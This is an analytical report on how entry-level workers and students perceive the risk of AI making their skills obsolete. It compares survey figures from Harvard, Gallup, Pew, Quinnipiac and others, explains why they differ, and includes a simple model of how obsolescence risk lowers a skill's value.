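# Entry-level workers' fear that AI will replace their skills, and its effect on hiring and career choices

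## What does it mean to fear that AI will make one's skills obsolete?

Skill obsolescence is the loss of a skill's market value because technology can do the same work more cheaply. It is much older than AI. Gschwendt, Viarengo and Zöllner (2026) note in *Generative AI and Career Choices* that typesetting and watchmaking were once widespread apprenticeships in Switzerland, but technological change has since reduced both to niche occupations. Generative AI, which produces text, code, images or other content on request, has raised the same prospect in occupations that most people thought safe. This prospect weighs especially on entry-level workers, who are in a first job or the first few years of an occupation, or about to enter one. They are deciding what to study, which trade to learn and where to apply. Believing that a skill will soon be worthless could change any of those decisions, even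 if the belief is false.

For decades, people who worried about automation pictured robots and routine work, and they were mostly right. Computers took over tasks that follow fixed rules, while employment in non-routine office and professional work grew. *This Time It's Different* (Goller, Gschwendt and Wolter, 2023) describes a sudden shift in perception after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, because the new systems could do non-routine, cognitive and language-heavy tasks. Swiss teenagers' searches for apprenticeships moved in the same direction. Gallup's *More U.S. Workers Fear Technology Making Their Jobs Obsolete* reports that the share of college-educated workers with this fear rose from 8% in 2021 to 20% in 2023, while the share among workers without a degree stayed at about 24%. Lydia Saad, who directs Gallup's US social research, told Axios in 2023 that ChatGPT seemed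 "the obvious catalyst". Two polls taken two years apart cannot prove that ChatGPT caused the rise, but none of the other five job worries that Gallup tracks, such as layoffs and wage cuts, rose significantly over the same period, so a general loss of confidence in the economy is an unlikely explanation.

### Four different fears

Someone who fears that AI will make them obsolete may be worried about losing their job, never getting a first job, seeing their skills lose value, or losing out to people who use AI better. Pollsters often group these fears together, although each would call for a different response.

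The fear researchers have studied longest is job insecurity, the fear of losing one's current job. Zhang, Long and Chen (2026) point out in *When AI threatens future careers* that university students have no job to lose, so the usual questions about job insecurity don't measure what troubles them.

Students may fear that nobody will hire them. This harm would not show up in layoff figures, because an employer who stops recruiting juniors doesn't dismiss anyone. In a survey by JFF, a US organisation that works on employment and training, 39% of workers with less than a year's experience said AI had made it harder to get a job, compared with 25% of more experienced workers. These figures measure perceptions, since few applicants learn why an employer turned them down.

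A skill can also lose its value while its owner stays employed. A translator might keep their job but find that it now consists of checking machine output, for lower pay and with no prospect of promotion. Psychologists call part of this qualitative job insecurity. *On the Reciprocal Relationship between Quantitative and Qualitative Job Insecurity and Outcomes* defines it as the threat of losing valued features of a job, such as career opportunities or income growth, and distinguishes it from quantitative insecurity, the threat of losing the job itself. A bookkeeper whose firm goes bankrupt, by contrast, loses a job but can sell the same skill elsewhere.

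*Comparing Human Ability with Generative AI*, a 2026 paper on journalism and communication students, proposes that students come to think a skill is losing its value when they compare their own work with AI's, notice a gap, and treat it as evidence about future demand for human expertise. The last step is weak because whether employers keep paying for a human skill also depends on cost, how often the AI makes mistakes, and who is held responsible for them.

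The fear of losing out to better AI users, by contrast, assumes that the jobs will survive, so it gives people a reason to learn the tools but no particular reason to leave the field. Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon (2026), in *Impacts of AI in Higher Education*, found that 84% of respondents at Dartmouth College thought AI was changing the jobs in their intended field rather than eliminating them. Dartmouth is highly selective, so its students may have better prospects than most. In the accompanying national sample of 1,003 US college students, 55% said strong AI skills would be important for their careers, and 39% felt they had to use AI because their peers did, according to Dartmouth's summary of the survey (2026). The 39% figure mostly concerns coursework, so it is only a rough guide to how students feel about the job market.

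Some evidence from people already in work supports this fear. People Matters, a trade publication, reports a Gallup analysis in which technology workers who used AI at least monthly had a predicted layoff risk of about 6%, compared with 18% for those who used it less. Gallup adjusted for age, education and industry, but employers may have kept the people whose roles gave them more use for AI, in which case adopting the tools would not have prevented the others' layoffs.

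Estimates of how many workers fear becoming obsolete depend heavily on how the question is worded. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of US workers worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete. A month earlier, a Harris Poll survey for the testing organisation ETS had found that 58% of workers feared becoming "professionally obsolete", according to HCAMag's *What's 'FOBO'?* (short for "fear of becoming obsolete"). "Professionally obsolete" is the broader phrase because it also covers people who fear falling behind in their profession but don't expect their job to vanish. Other pollsters ask about the country as a whole. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026), for example, reports views on what AI will do to jobs across the United States, but many people expect trouble for others that they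 do not expect for themselves.

### Anxiety and expectation

Any of the four fears can be an anxiety, an expectation or both. An expectation is a belief about what will happen, and a complete one has a probability and a date. Someone who puts the chance of losing their career to AI at 5% may lie awake over it, while someone who puts it at 60% may feel calm because they already plan to retrain.

Research on job insecurity has for years distinguished the perceived likelihood of losing a job ("cognitive" insecurity) from worry about losing it ("affective" insecurity). Görgens-Ekermans, Ghezzi and colleagues (2024), in *Measurement invariance of cognitive and affective job insecurity*, tested a separate scale for each on about 1,900 workers in China, Italy, South Africa and the United States, and concluded that future studies should measure both. Studies of AI do not always measure them separately.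 *Job Anxiety in Post-Secondary Computer Science Students Caused by Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a score of 4.54 out of 7 for a combination of stress about career prospects and the belief that AI could displace the students' future roles. A student who thought displacement was likely but felt no stress would have had no clear way to report that.

In Gallup's surveys, more workers worry than expect to lose their job. While 27% worry, Kemp reports in *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* that 18% of 23,717 US employees surveyed in February 2026 thought it very or somewhat likely that AI or automation would eliminate their job within five years. The share choosing "very likely" has mostly been 3% to 4%, according to Makridis in *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do*. A headline could accurately use any of these figures, though the gaps between them are approximate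 because they come from different surveys some months apart.

Economists prefer to ask for a number because words such as "somewhat likely" mean different things to different people. In *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) asked US workers for the probability, from 0 to 100%, that they would lose their job to generative AI in the next two years. The average answer was 20%, but a minority with high estimates pulled it up. Among workers who did not use AI at work, 53% gave a figure below 5%, as did 40% of those who did use it.

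People who expect AI to replace jobs tend to be more anxious about their careers. In *Career anxiety in the age of artificial intelligence*, a 2026 survey of university students in Bangladesh, those who expected AI to replace human jobs within one to five years reported the most career anxiety, and those who thought it never would reported the least. But *Is employment anxiety among vocal music students associated with AI replacement concerns?* (2026) found that singers' anxiety about employment was more closely linked to their general unease about AI than to a belief that AI could take over vocal performance. Its questions about replacement covered only performance as a whole, not teaching or the other work singers do. Both studies surveyed people at a single point in time, so neither can show whether the belief causes the anxiety or anxious people make gloomier forecasts.

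### AI exposure and automation risk

Researchers compare these beliefs with labour market conditions using two measures of occupations, which are easy to confuse.

AI exposure is a score for how much of an occupation's work AI could do or assist. Hartley and colleagues use a score that Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024. It combines ratings of whether a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, could at least halve the time each task in the occupation takes without lowering quality. Other exposure scores can lead to different conclusions about the same labour market. Jobs may or may not disappear in an occupation with a high score. If a report takes half as long to write, a firm can employ half as many writers or commission twice as many reports. Workers' expectations of losing their jobs are only loosely related to exposure. In Hartley and colleagues' survey, the average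 expected chance of job loss was 21% in more exposed occupations and 16% in less exposed ones.

Automation risk is the probability that technology will replace an occupation within a stated period. In a survey of Swiss adolescents aged around 15, Gschwendt and colleagues defined it for respondents as the risk that a whole occupation would disappear within five years. They described this separately from the share of daily tasks that a worker would do with generative AI. An occupation can involve constant use of AI but face little risk of replacement, and a teenager may dislike working with a chatbot without fearing that AI will replace the occupation.

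### What a beginner stands to lose

Beginners have particular reasons to take automation risk seriously. Employers usually start them on simpler tasks. The recruitment company Randstad surveyed 27,000 workers and 1,225 employers and concluded that AI and automation are increasingly replacing "low-complexity, transactional roles", according to FBC News (2026). Makridis, advising managers on how to calm such fears, also says that workers with less seniority, fewer outside credentials and shorter track records have the fewest ways to reassure themselves.

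Most Swiss teenagers choose one of about 240 apprenticeship occupations at around 15 and then train for three or four years. Goller and colleagues observe that if technology can soon perform the tasks apprentices trained for, they lose that investment and must make another. These teenagers are building what economists call human capital, the skills and knowledge that raise a person's earnings and take time or money to acquire. Its value, like that of a machine or a house, depends on how long it will last.

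A simple formula shows how sensitive that value is. Suppose a skill adds *w* dollars a year to a worker's pay. Money that arrives later is worth less today, and the discount rate *r* measures how much less per year. Suppose also that in every year there is a chance *h* that technology makes the skill worthless. A payment *t* years away then shrinks twice, once for the wait and once for the chance that the skill will not survive to earn it. Together these multiply the payment by *e*^(−(*r*+*h*)*t*), and adding up all future payments gives

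value = *w* / (*r* + *h*)

The risk of obsolescence has the same effect on a skill's value as a higher discount rate. At a discount rate of 3%, a skill that earns a premium of $10,000 a year is worth 10,000 / 0.03, or about $333,000, if there is no risk. A 5% yearly risk lowers that to $125,000, and a 10% risk to about $77,000. The first few percentage points of risk cause most of the loss.

The formula assumes that the worker's career never ends, that the risk of obsolescence stays constant, and that the skill loses all its value when it becomes obsolete. It also assumes that the worker already has the skill. The table relaxes some of these assumptions one at a time, keeping the same premium and discount rate.

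| Yearly risk of obsolescence | Basic formula | 40-year career | Only half the premium lost | Four years of training first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $333,000 | $233,000 | $333,000 | $296,000 |
| 5% | $125,000 | $120,000 | $229,000 | $91,000 |
| 10% | $77,000 | $76,000 | $205,000 | $46,000 |

Limiting the career to 40 years lowers the value of a safe skill considerably but barely changes the value of a risky one, which will probably be obsolete before its owner retires. Assuming partial rather than total loss makes a large difference, and is often more realistic, since some of what an apprentice learns is useful in other occupations. If the 5% risk begins only after ten safe years, the basic value rises from $125,000 to about $179,000. The last column shows the value for a beginner, who also faces the risk during training and may see the skill become obsolete before earning anything from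 it.

Survey answers about job loss can't be used directly as *h*, because a person who loses a job can often take the skill to another employer. Workers in Hartley and colleagues' survey put their chance of losing a job at 20% over two years on average, or roughly 11% a year. Using that rate in the formula would cut the value of the $333,000 skill to about $71,000. But *h* should reflect only what workers believe about the skill itself, and pollsters seldom ask about that.

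Beginners have an advantage over established workers because they have not yet invested in the skill and can still choose a different one. They can use the formula to compare occupations. Under its basic assumptions, an occupation with a 5% yearly risk would have to offer a premium of nearly $27,000 to match a $10,000 premium in a safe one. Over a 40-year career, the required premium is about $19,000.

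## How many young workers and students are afraid?

About six in ten young Americans see AI as a threat to their job prospects, and about a quarter see it as a major one. These figures come from the *Harvard Youth Poll* (2025), a twice-yearly survey by Harvard's Institute of Politics (IOP). The polling company Ipsos questioned 2,040 US residents aged 18 to 29 between 3 and 7 November 2025. Ipsos recruits its panel at random, so respondents didn't volunteer out of interest in the subject. The margin of error was about three percentage points.

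In a poll for Harvard IOP (2025), Ipsos asked "how much of a threat, if at all, to your job prospects" AI was, and then asked the same about outsourcing and immigration. For AI, 26% answered "a major threat", 33% "a minor threat" and 23% "no threat", while 16% didn't know. Harvard added the major and minor threats together to get 59%. The equivalent totals were 48% for outsourcing and 31% for immigration. Among people who gave an opinion about AI, 72% considered it a threat.

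Ipsos also asked whether AI would "create more opportunities for you or take away more opportunities from you". Only 44% thought it would take away more, while 14% thought it would create more and the rest expected no change or didn't know. So at least a quarter of the people who saw AI as a threat to their job prospects did not say it would take away more opportunities from them than it created.

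Ipsos questioned 2,024 people for the newest edition between 30 September and 7 October 2026, and 64% said AI replacing jobs was a serious threat to their long-term financial security, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Democratic Youth Vote Dominates Midterm Predictions, Harvard Poll Finds* (2026). This figure can't be compared directly with the earlier 59% because the question had changed, and someone can feel confident of finding work next year and still worry about their finances at 50. Larger shares said the same of rising prices (79%), trade wars (68%) and the power of large corporations (68%), according to Peck and Talev's *Young Americans are losing faith in the future — and Trump* (2026).

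Few young people bring up AI unprompted. In the November 2025 poll, Ipsos asked them to name, in their own words, the national issue that concerned them most, and 2% said jobs or unemployment. Harvard's list of answers includes some that only 1% of respondents gave, but AI is not on it. The question was about the country, so it may have missed people who worry mainly about how AI will affect them personally.

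### Forecasts for the country and for oneself

Figures are higher when surveys ask about national employment. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) asked 3,488 US adults in June 2026 whether AI would lead to more jobs, fewer jobs or not much difference in the United States "over the next 20 years", with "not sure" as another option. Among those under 30, 73% expected fewer jobs, up from 61% in August 2024, as McClain and Park report. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), on a survey with Bentley University, asked about the next ten years. Among 18- to 29-year-olds, 75% expected fewer jobs, up from 62% in 2025, and 5% expected more, down from 14%. Young people's opinions have probably changed, since two separate polls with different questions found nearly the same level and a similar rise.

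These forecasts are a poor guide to how safe people feel in their own jobs. Quinnipiac University's regular national poll asked about both in March 2026. *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University, 2026) reports that seven in ten Americans thought AI would cut jobs, up from 56% a year earlier according to the university's trend tables. Among Generation Z, here meaning adults born from 1997 to 2008, 81% expected fewer job opportunities (The Decoder, *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*). But only 26% of the same generation were concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete (Briefly, *30% of Americans worry that AI will make their jobs obsolete*), and just 7% were very concerned.

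Part of that 55-point gap arises because the two results cover different groups of people. eWeek's *Most Americans Now Say AI Will Do More Harm Than Good* gives the results on people's own jobs for employed adults only. A student without a job who fears never being hired therefore counts towards the 81% but is left out of the other figure.

The rest of the gap could exist even if people's predictions were accurate. If AI eliminated one job in ten, everyone could correctly predict that the country would have fewer jobs, and nine in ten workers could correctly predict that they would keep theirs. People may still be too hopeful about their own jobs, but a poll can't show that until we know the outcome.

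The contrast also appears when pollsters ask about AI's effects in general. In August 2026 the Harris Poll surveyed 1,007 Americans aged 18 to 25 for Just Capital, a non-profit that rates how companies behave. *Does Gen Z Feel Ready To Thrive In an AI-Powered Economy?* (Just Capital, 2026) reports that 42% expected AI to do them personally more good than harm, but only 32% expected that for the country. Pew's respondents were gloomier about both themselves and society. *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 20% of adults under 30 expected AI to affect them positively over the next 20 years, and 37% expected it to affect them negatively. For society, the figures were 14% and 48%.

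### Why the figures run from 26% to 89%

In a May 2026 survey for the broadcaster CNBC, SurveyMonkey (2026) found that 65% of students thought AI was taking away job opportunities for entry-level workers. Just Capital asked recent graduates about their own prospects, and 47% were concerned that AI would reduce their ability to get an entry-level job in their field.

The highest figure comes from the job site Monster's *2026 Graduate AI Readiness Report* (2026), in which 89% of recent and upcoming graduates worried that AI or automation could replace entry-level roles, up from 64% in 2025. Even graduates who feel sure of getting a job can share this worry, because it is about entry-level roles in general, concerns only a possibility, and covers other labour-saving technology as well as AI.

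The table puts the main results for young people in order of size.

| Source | Who answered | What they said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard IOP | Ages 18–29, November 2025 | AI is a major threat to my job prospects | 26% |
| Briefly | Generation Z in Quinnipiac's poll, March 2026 | I am concerned that AI may make my job obsolete | 26% |
| Just Capital | Recent graduates aged 18–25, August 2026 | I am concerned that AI will make it harder to get an entry-level job in my field | 47% |
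| Harvard IOP | Ages 18–29, November 2025 | AI is a major or minor threat to my job prospects | 59% |
| The Harvard Crimson | Ages 18–29, autumn 2026 | AI replacing jobs is a serious threat to my long-term financial security | 64% |
| SurveyMonkey | Students, May 2026 | AI is taking away opportunities for entry-level workers | 65% |
| McClain and Park | Ages 18–29, June 2026 | The US will have fewer jobs over 20 years | 73% |
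| Gallup | Ages 18–29, 2026 | The US will have fewer jobs over 10 years | 75% |
| The Decoder | Generation Z in Quinnipiac's poll, March 2026 | There will be fewer job opportunities | 81% |
| Monster | Graduates, 2026 | I am concerned that AI or automation could replace entry-level roles | 89% |

Sampling error can't explain much of this spread, since a random sample of 1,000 people has a margin of error of only about three points. The subject of the question explains more, because all the figures above 70% are about the country or entry-level roles in general, while all those below 60% are about the respondent's own prospects.

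The answer options matter almost as much. Harvard's figure rises from 26% to 59% when it includes people who see AI as only a minor threat. In Quinnipiac's poll, most of the young people who were concerned about their own job were only "somewhat" concerned. A "don't know" option lowers the figures because people with no firm view don't have to pick a side.

How far a poll can be trusted also depends on how the pollster finds respondents. Harvard and Pew use panels that aim to represent a whole population. The Harris Poll reports a "Bayesian credible interval" for its online surveys instead of a conventional margin of error, as pollsters often do when they have not drawn a random sample. A non-random sample can be accurate if the pollster's weighting corrects well for the kinds of people who sign up.

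Monster's methodology note describes a survey of more than 1,000 employed US workers about what puts them off in a hiring process. Only 17% of them belonged to Generation Z and 28% were baby boomers, born between 1946 and 1964, so this can't be a sample of recent and upcoming graduates. Monster may have attached the note from another survey by mistake, but in that case the note doesn't show who gave the 89% answer. The 25-point rise in a year is also about twice the rise Gallup found among young adults over a similar period. A rise is believable, but the 89% figure is too poorly documented to use as an estimate.

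Monster also has a commercial interest in the subject, because it sells job-search services, including a résumé builder, and its report on graduates' fears includes job-hunting advice. Randstad, a recruitment company, has a similar interest. Such interests can influence which questions a company asks and which answers it publicises, though they don't make its numbers false. Harvard's poll is the better guide to what young people fear for themselves, because its sample is random, its wording is published and it isn't tied to a product.

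### AI or the economy?

Young Americans are pessimistic about more than AI. In Harvard's autumn 2026 poll, 9% said the country was heading in the right direction, the lowest share in the poll's history. The share who expected to be better off than their parents had fallen from 30% to 25% in under a year. Harvard IOP's *Survey of Young Americans’ Attitudes toward Politics and Public Service* (2026) asked 342 students at four-year colleges that spring how easily their classmates would find a permanent job. The question mentioned the state of the economy but not AI, and 70% expected their classmates to have difficulty. Young people's pessimism about AI may therefore be partly due to a more general pessimism.

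SurveyMonkey asked students directly about AI's effect on their outlook, and 56% said it had made them more pessimistic about the job market. People can misjudge why they feel as they do, and naming one cause in the question encourages them to blame it. When workers had to pick the biggest threat to their job security, 42% chose the economy and 17% chose AI. Someone who calls AI a serious threat in one poll could easily choose something else in a poll that allows only one answer.

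In Axios' *Youth poll* of 1,075 adults aged 18 to 34, conducted with Generation Lab between 29 July and 4 August 2026, 27% believed that they or someone they knew had already lost a job because an employer had replaced them with AI. Axios comments that the true share of jobs lost to AI is smaller, which is compatible with the poll result. If 1% of workers had lost a job this way, the losses were spread at random, and each respondent knew what had happened to 30 other workers, about 27% of respondents would truthfully answer yes.

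They could also be wrong about the cause, since an employer may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, or make cuts because of AI without saying so. Cyrus Beschloss, Generation Lab's chief executive, told Axios that with AI "it's easy to point to one faceless thing as the cause". Even if some are mistaken, a quarter of young adults think they know someone who lost work to AI, and that may make the risk feel closer than a national forecast does.

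### Are the young more afraid than their elders?

Young adults are mostly no more pessimistic than older adults about AI's effect on jobs. In Pew's June 2026 survey, 73% of adults under 30 expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs, compared with 74% of those aged 30 to 49, 72% of those aged 50 to 64 and 63% of those over 65. In Gallup's survey, 75% of young adults expected fewer jobs, compared with 79% of all adults and 84% of those aged 45 to 59. In Quinnipiac's survey, however, 81% of Generation Z expected fewer jobs, ten points more than millennials and about 15 points more than older generations.

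Young workers were less worried than millennials about the job they already had. In Quinnipiac's poll, 34% of millennials feared that AI would make their job obsolete, compared with 26% of Generation Z, and millennials were twice as likely to be very concerned. One reason may be that many people in their early twenties have jobs they intend to leave anyway. A 40-year-old with a mortgage and 15 years in one occupation has more to lose if their job disappears.

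Young people's views have changed the fastest. Between 2024 and 2026, the share expecting fewer jobs rose by 12 points among the under-30s in Pew's surveys, by 8 among those aged 30 to 49 and by no more than 5 among older people. The under-30s had been more hopeful than the middle-aged, but are now about as pessimistic.

Young people also have a more negative view of AI as a whole, not just of its effect on jobs. Gottfried and colleagues found that 37% of under-30s expected AI to affect them badly, compared with 28% to 30% in every older group. Some of that difference reflects uncertainty among the oldest, since 29% of people over 65 were unsure, compared with 12% of under-30s. But people aged 30 to 49 were nearly as sure of their views as the under-30s, and 26% of them expected a good effect and 30% a bad one. In Gallup's survey, 47% of adults under 30 thought AI did more harm than good,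 compared with 39% of all adults.

Fear may depend more on being about to enter the labour market than on age. SurveyMonkey found that AI had made 56% of students more pessimistic about the job market, compared with 39% of workers. Students were also more likely to think that AI was taking away entry-level opportunities (65%, compared with 53% of workers).

### Sex, education and field

Young women are more worried than young men. In Harvard's November 2025 poll, 48% of women and 40% of men expected AI to take away more opportunities from them than it created. With roughly 1,000 people of each sex, chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large. Just Capital found a similar difference, with 56% of young men but only 45% of young women unconcerned about AI cutting entry-level jobs in their field. Optimism about entry-level work differed more by sex than by area of study. None of these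 polls shows why. Women may be entering occupations they consider more vulnerable, or they may be more cautious about AI whatever their occupation.

In Harvard's poll, 49% of graduates expected AI to take away opportunities, compared with 42% of people who had no degree and were not studying for one. But graduates were also more likely to expect a gain (18%, compared with 11%). They seem to have firmer views, perhaps because AI is more relevant to the jobs they want. Views differed more by party than by education. Among young Democrats, 52% expected to lose opportunities, compared with 37% of young Republicans, although clear majorities of both groups saw at least a minor threat to their job prospects.

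Among workers of all ages, worry is highest in industries where people mostly work at a computer. SurveyMonkey found that 37% of technology workers felt less secure in their job because of AI, compared with 25% in finance and business services and 9% in construction and the skilled trades.

The pattern is less clear among students. About two-thirds of those studying computer science (65%), social science (66%) and physical science (66%) rated the job market as only fair or poor. About half of engineering and health sciences students did. These ratings reflect everything that affects hiring, and AI is unlikely to be the main reason physical science students are as pessimistic as computer science students. When SurveyMonkey asked specifically about AI, 39% of students said they had changed their field of study because of it or had considered doing so, though only 10% had switched.

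### Do people who use AI fear it less?

SurveyMonkey's results give only limited support to the idea that familiarity with AI calms people. Among workers who used AI daily or weekly, 35% said AI made them more pessimistic about the job market, slightly below the 39% of all workers, and 36% said it made them more optimistic. On their own job, 24% of frequent users felt less secure because of AI, compared with 19% of all workers, but 27% felt more secure. Frequent use goes with stronger opinions, both positive and negative. Consistent with this, workers in Hartley and colleagues' survey who used AI were less likely than non-users to put their risk of losing their job below 5%.

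Comparisons between AI users and non-users are hard to interpret. Technology workers probably use AI more than builders do, and their industry is changing faster, so their insecurity may not come from their own use. Dislike of AI can also keep people from using it. In SurveyMonkey's survey, 72% of students had at some point avoided AI because of moral, privacy or accuracy concerns. If the people most hostile to AI avoid it, regular users will seem calmer even if using AI doesn't reduce fear.

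Tamilla Triantoro, a professor of business analytics at Quinnipiac, told The Decoder that "AI fluency and optimism here are moving in opposite directions". This is true between generations, because the youngest adults know AI best and are the most pessimistic about its effect on jobs. It doesn't show that heavy users within a generation are more pessimistic. Pew's figures suggest that chatbot use doesn't explain why young adults are more pessimistic than older ones. Adults aged 30 to 49 use chatbots about as much as adults under 30 do (61% and 66%) and are slightly more likely to use them daily (34% and 31%), yet fewer of them expect AI to affect them badly.

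Many young people fear AI without using it regularly. In Harvard's November 2025 poll, 35% said they regularly used tools such as ChatGPT, while 59% saw AI as a threat to their job prospects. At least 24% of respondents therefore saw a threat without being regular users. Their fear probably comes more from the news, their friends or the job market than from their own experience with the tools.

### Entry-level workers around the world

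All these polls come from the United States. The consulting firm PwC, working with the World Economic Forum, published more hopeful figures from a 2025 survey of 9,394 entry-level employees in 48 economies. Brown (2026), in *How AI is changing early careers*, reports that 47% were curious about AI's impact on their work, 38% excited and 29% worried. These shares add up to more than 100% because some people reported more than one feeling, so some of the worried workers may also have been excited.

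PwC's survey does not establish that young people elsewhere are less afraid. Its respondents already had jobs, so it left out students and jobless applicants, and its entry-level workers included older people. The question was about their own work, which worries people much less than the job market does, according to Quinnipiac's results. An average over 48 economies can also hide countries where most young workers are hopeful and others where most are frightened. PwC sells advice to employers that are adopting AI, so it has as much reason to publicise reassuring figures as Monster has to publicise alarming ones.

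Unlike most of the American pollsters, PwC also asked about skills. Just over a quarter of these entry-level workers believed that half or fewer of their current skills would still be relevant in three years. A similar share were worried, but this question measured expectation rather than worry.

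## How soon do they expect AI to replace their skills?

In 2024, General Assembly, which sells technology training, asked 1,180 employed US adults and 393 senior managers whether AI could replace them. Berger (2024), in *Most Gen Zers are terrified of AI taking their jobs*, reported that 62% of Generation Z thought AI could replace them within the next decade, while 6% of directors and vice-presidents saw a threat to their own jobs. Half of millennials saw at least some chance of replacement, as did 44% of Generation X and 24% of baby boomers. Most boomers will have retired within ten years, so their low figure may have little to do with confidence in their skills.

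Berger's 6% figure is doubtful. *Most Leaders Have No AI Training*, General Assembly's own announcement, reports that 26% of the managers thought there was a chance that AI could replace their jobs in the next ten years. The 6% may come from a separate question, since a manager can see some chance of replacement without regarding AI as a threat. If 26% is the right comparison, young workers were a little over twice as likely as managers to see a risk, not ten times.

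General Assembly also had a commercial interest in promoting training. Its announcement led with the finding that 58% of the managers had never taken an AI course, and its chief executive, Daniele Grassi, said that company leaders needed to "upskill for the AI era, too".

### Why "could replace within ten years" is not a forecast

Workers can say that AI could replace them whether they put the chance at 5% or 95%. If the 62% of Generation Z workers who said this all had a 10% chance in mind, and the rest saw no chance, then Generation Z workers as a group would expect AI to replace about 6 in every 100 of them. If the 62% had a 90% chance in mind, the figure would be about 56 in every 100.

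The answer "within ten years" also covers both someone who expects to lose their job next spring and someone who expects to lose it in nine years, although only the first has a reason to change course immediately.

Other surveys from 2024 have the same weakness. The consulting firm BCG found that 49% of regular users of generative AI believed their jobs could disappear within a decade, compared with 24% of non-users, according to Allwork.Space's *Half of GenAI Users Fear Job Loss in the Next Decade* (2024). EduBirdie, an essay-writing website for students, asked about worry rather than expectation and found that three in five members of Generation Z worried about losing their job to AI within the decade, according to Fortune (2024).

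D2L, a company that sells learning software, asked 3,000 US workers about a much shorter period. According to PSHRA, an association for public-sector personnel managers, 43% thought a worker with better AI skills could replace them in the next year. The share was 52% among Generation Z. CMM's *Gen Z Workers Worried About Getting Replaced by AI* (2024) presented that 52% as a fear of replacement by AI itself, although D2L had asked about replacement by workers with better AI skills.

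### What happens when people must give odds

Percentages are lower when pollsters ask how likely job loss is. In February 2026, 18% of US employees told Gallup that they were "very likely" or "somewhat likely" to lose their job within five years, up from 15% in 2025, according to LatestLY's *AI Adoption in American Workplaces Increases Amid Growing Concerns Over Job Displacement*. Kemp reports that the share was 23% in organisations that had adopted AI. Makridis found that people who used AI several times a week or more were over twice as likely to fear losing their job within five years as people who used it a few times a month or year.

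The Society for Human Resource Management (SHRM), a US professional association, asked workers to estimate the percentage chance that generative AI would displace their job within five years. SHRM's *Worker Expectations about Automation and Generative AI Job Displacement Risk* (2026) covers 9,146 people in 46 occupations. Of these respondents, 39% answered zero, and a clear majority answered 10% or less. In five occupations, however, four of them in computing, the median answer was at least 20%. SHRM surveyed 20,262 workers but analysed only occupations with enough respondents, so these results do not describe the whole workforce.

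These results are compatible with those of Hartley and colleagues, whose respondents gave an average chance of 20% over just two years, because a minority with high estimates pulled that average up. For example, if nine workers answer 5% and a tenth answers 100%, the average is 14.5%. About one in ten respondents who used AI at work put their risk above 50%. Users averaged 25% and non-users 18%.

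The 20% is also hard to take literally when compared with other surveys. In a 2024 Federal Reserve Bank of New York survey, which Hartley and colleagues cite, workers put their chance of losing their job for any reason within the next year at 13%. At that rate, the chance over two years would be about 24%, so the 20% would mean that AI accounts for most of the job loss workers expect. But SurveyMonkey found that far more workers see the economy as the biggest threat to their job than see AI that way. The results may conflict because Hartley and colleagues' question named only AI.

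The main figures from Gallup, SHRM and Hartley and colleagues cover workers of all ages and concern jobs, not skills. PwC's three-year question comes closer to entry-level workers' views of their own skills, and only about a quarter of them expected half or more of their skills to lose relevance. Randstad's 2026 survey asked about entry-level roles in general. *Half of Entry-Level Roles to Disappear in Next 5 Years* (Supply & Demand Chain Executive, 2026) reports that 42% of workers were concerned that at least half of such roles would disappear within five years, and that employers predicted this far more often. Pew's question about the number of US jobs covers two decades, according to *Young Adults' AI Job Anxiety Peaks, June 2026 Pew Survey* (Cross, 2026).

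| Period | Source | Who answered | What they said | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | PSHRA | Generation Z workers, 2024 | A worker with better AI skills could replace me | 52% |
| 2 years | Hartley and colleagues | US workers | The chance that I will lose my job to generative AI | 20% on average |
| 5 years | Kemp | US employees, 2026 | AI or automation is likely to eliminate my job | 18% |
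| 5 years | SHRM | US workers in 46 occupations, 2025 | There is no chance that generative AI will displace my job | 39% |
| 5 years | Supply & Demand Chain Executive | Workers, 2026 | I am concerned that half or more of entry-level roles will disappear | 42% |
| 10 years | Allwork.Space | Regular users of generative AI, 2024 | My job could disappear | 49% |
| 10 years | Berger | Generation Z workers, 2024 | AI could replace my job | 62% |
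| 20 years | Cross | US adults under 30, 2026 | There will be fewer jobs | 73% |

Many of the best-known polls use questions with no time limit, including Harvard's about threats to job prospects and Quinnipiac's and Just Capital's about people's own prospects. The computing students in *Job Anxiety in Post-Secondary Computer Science Students Caused by Artificial Intelligence* rated the statement that AI could replace or displace their "future career roles", which could mean jobs at any point in their careers.

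### Does the length of the period change the answer?

Workers should report a higher risk of losing their jobs to AI when a survey asks about a longer period. A worker who faces a steady 5% risk each year has a 10% chance of losing the job over two years, 23% over five years and 40% over ten. The survey results in the table do not follow such a curve, because the questions differ as much in wording as in the period they cover. To isolate the effect of the period, a pollster would have to ask randomly chosen groups the same question and change only the number of years.

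In a related experiment in March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang randomly divided 2,440 US adults into four groups (UC Merced, 2025). Three groups each read that experts expected AI to cause job losses by a different date (2026, 2030 or 2060), and the fourth read no date. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* reports that people who read that the change was imminent were not significantly more alarmed than those who read a distant date. Menon concluded that Americans' beliefs about automation are "stubborn". Some respondents may not have believed the date, or may have thought it applied to other people's jobs.

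The dates specialists give also depend heavily on how the question is worded. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. When the question was about the full automation of labour, the median date differed by more than 69 years. Some difference is reasonable, since employers may keep people in jobs that machines could do, but this one is longer than a typical career. Students' answers to a loosely worded question about "replacement" probably depend on wording at least as much.

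*When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), a Swedish survey of 1,026 adults, used a format that would suit students better. Respondents first said whether AI would bring about each of several changes. If they said yes, they chose when they expected it, on a six-point scale from less than one year to more than 20 years. This separates people who expect a change soon from people who expect it eventually. A college could use the same two steps to find out how many of its students expect AI to replace their skills before they graduate.

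### Students who expect human-level AI

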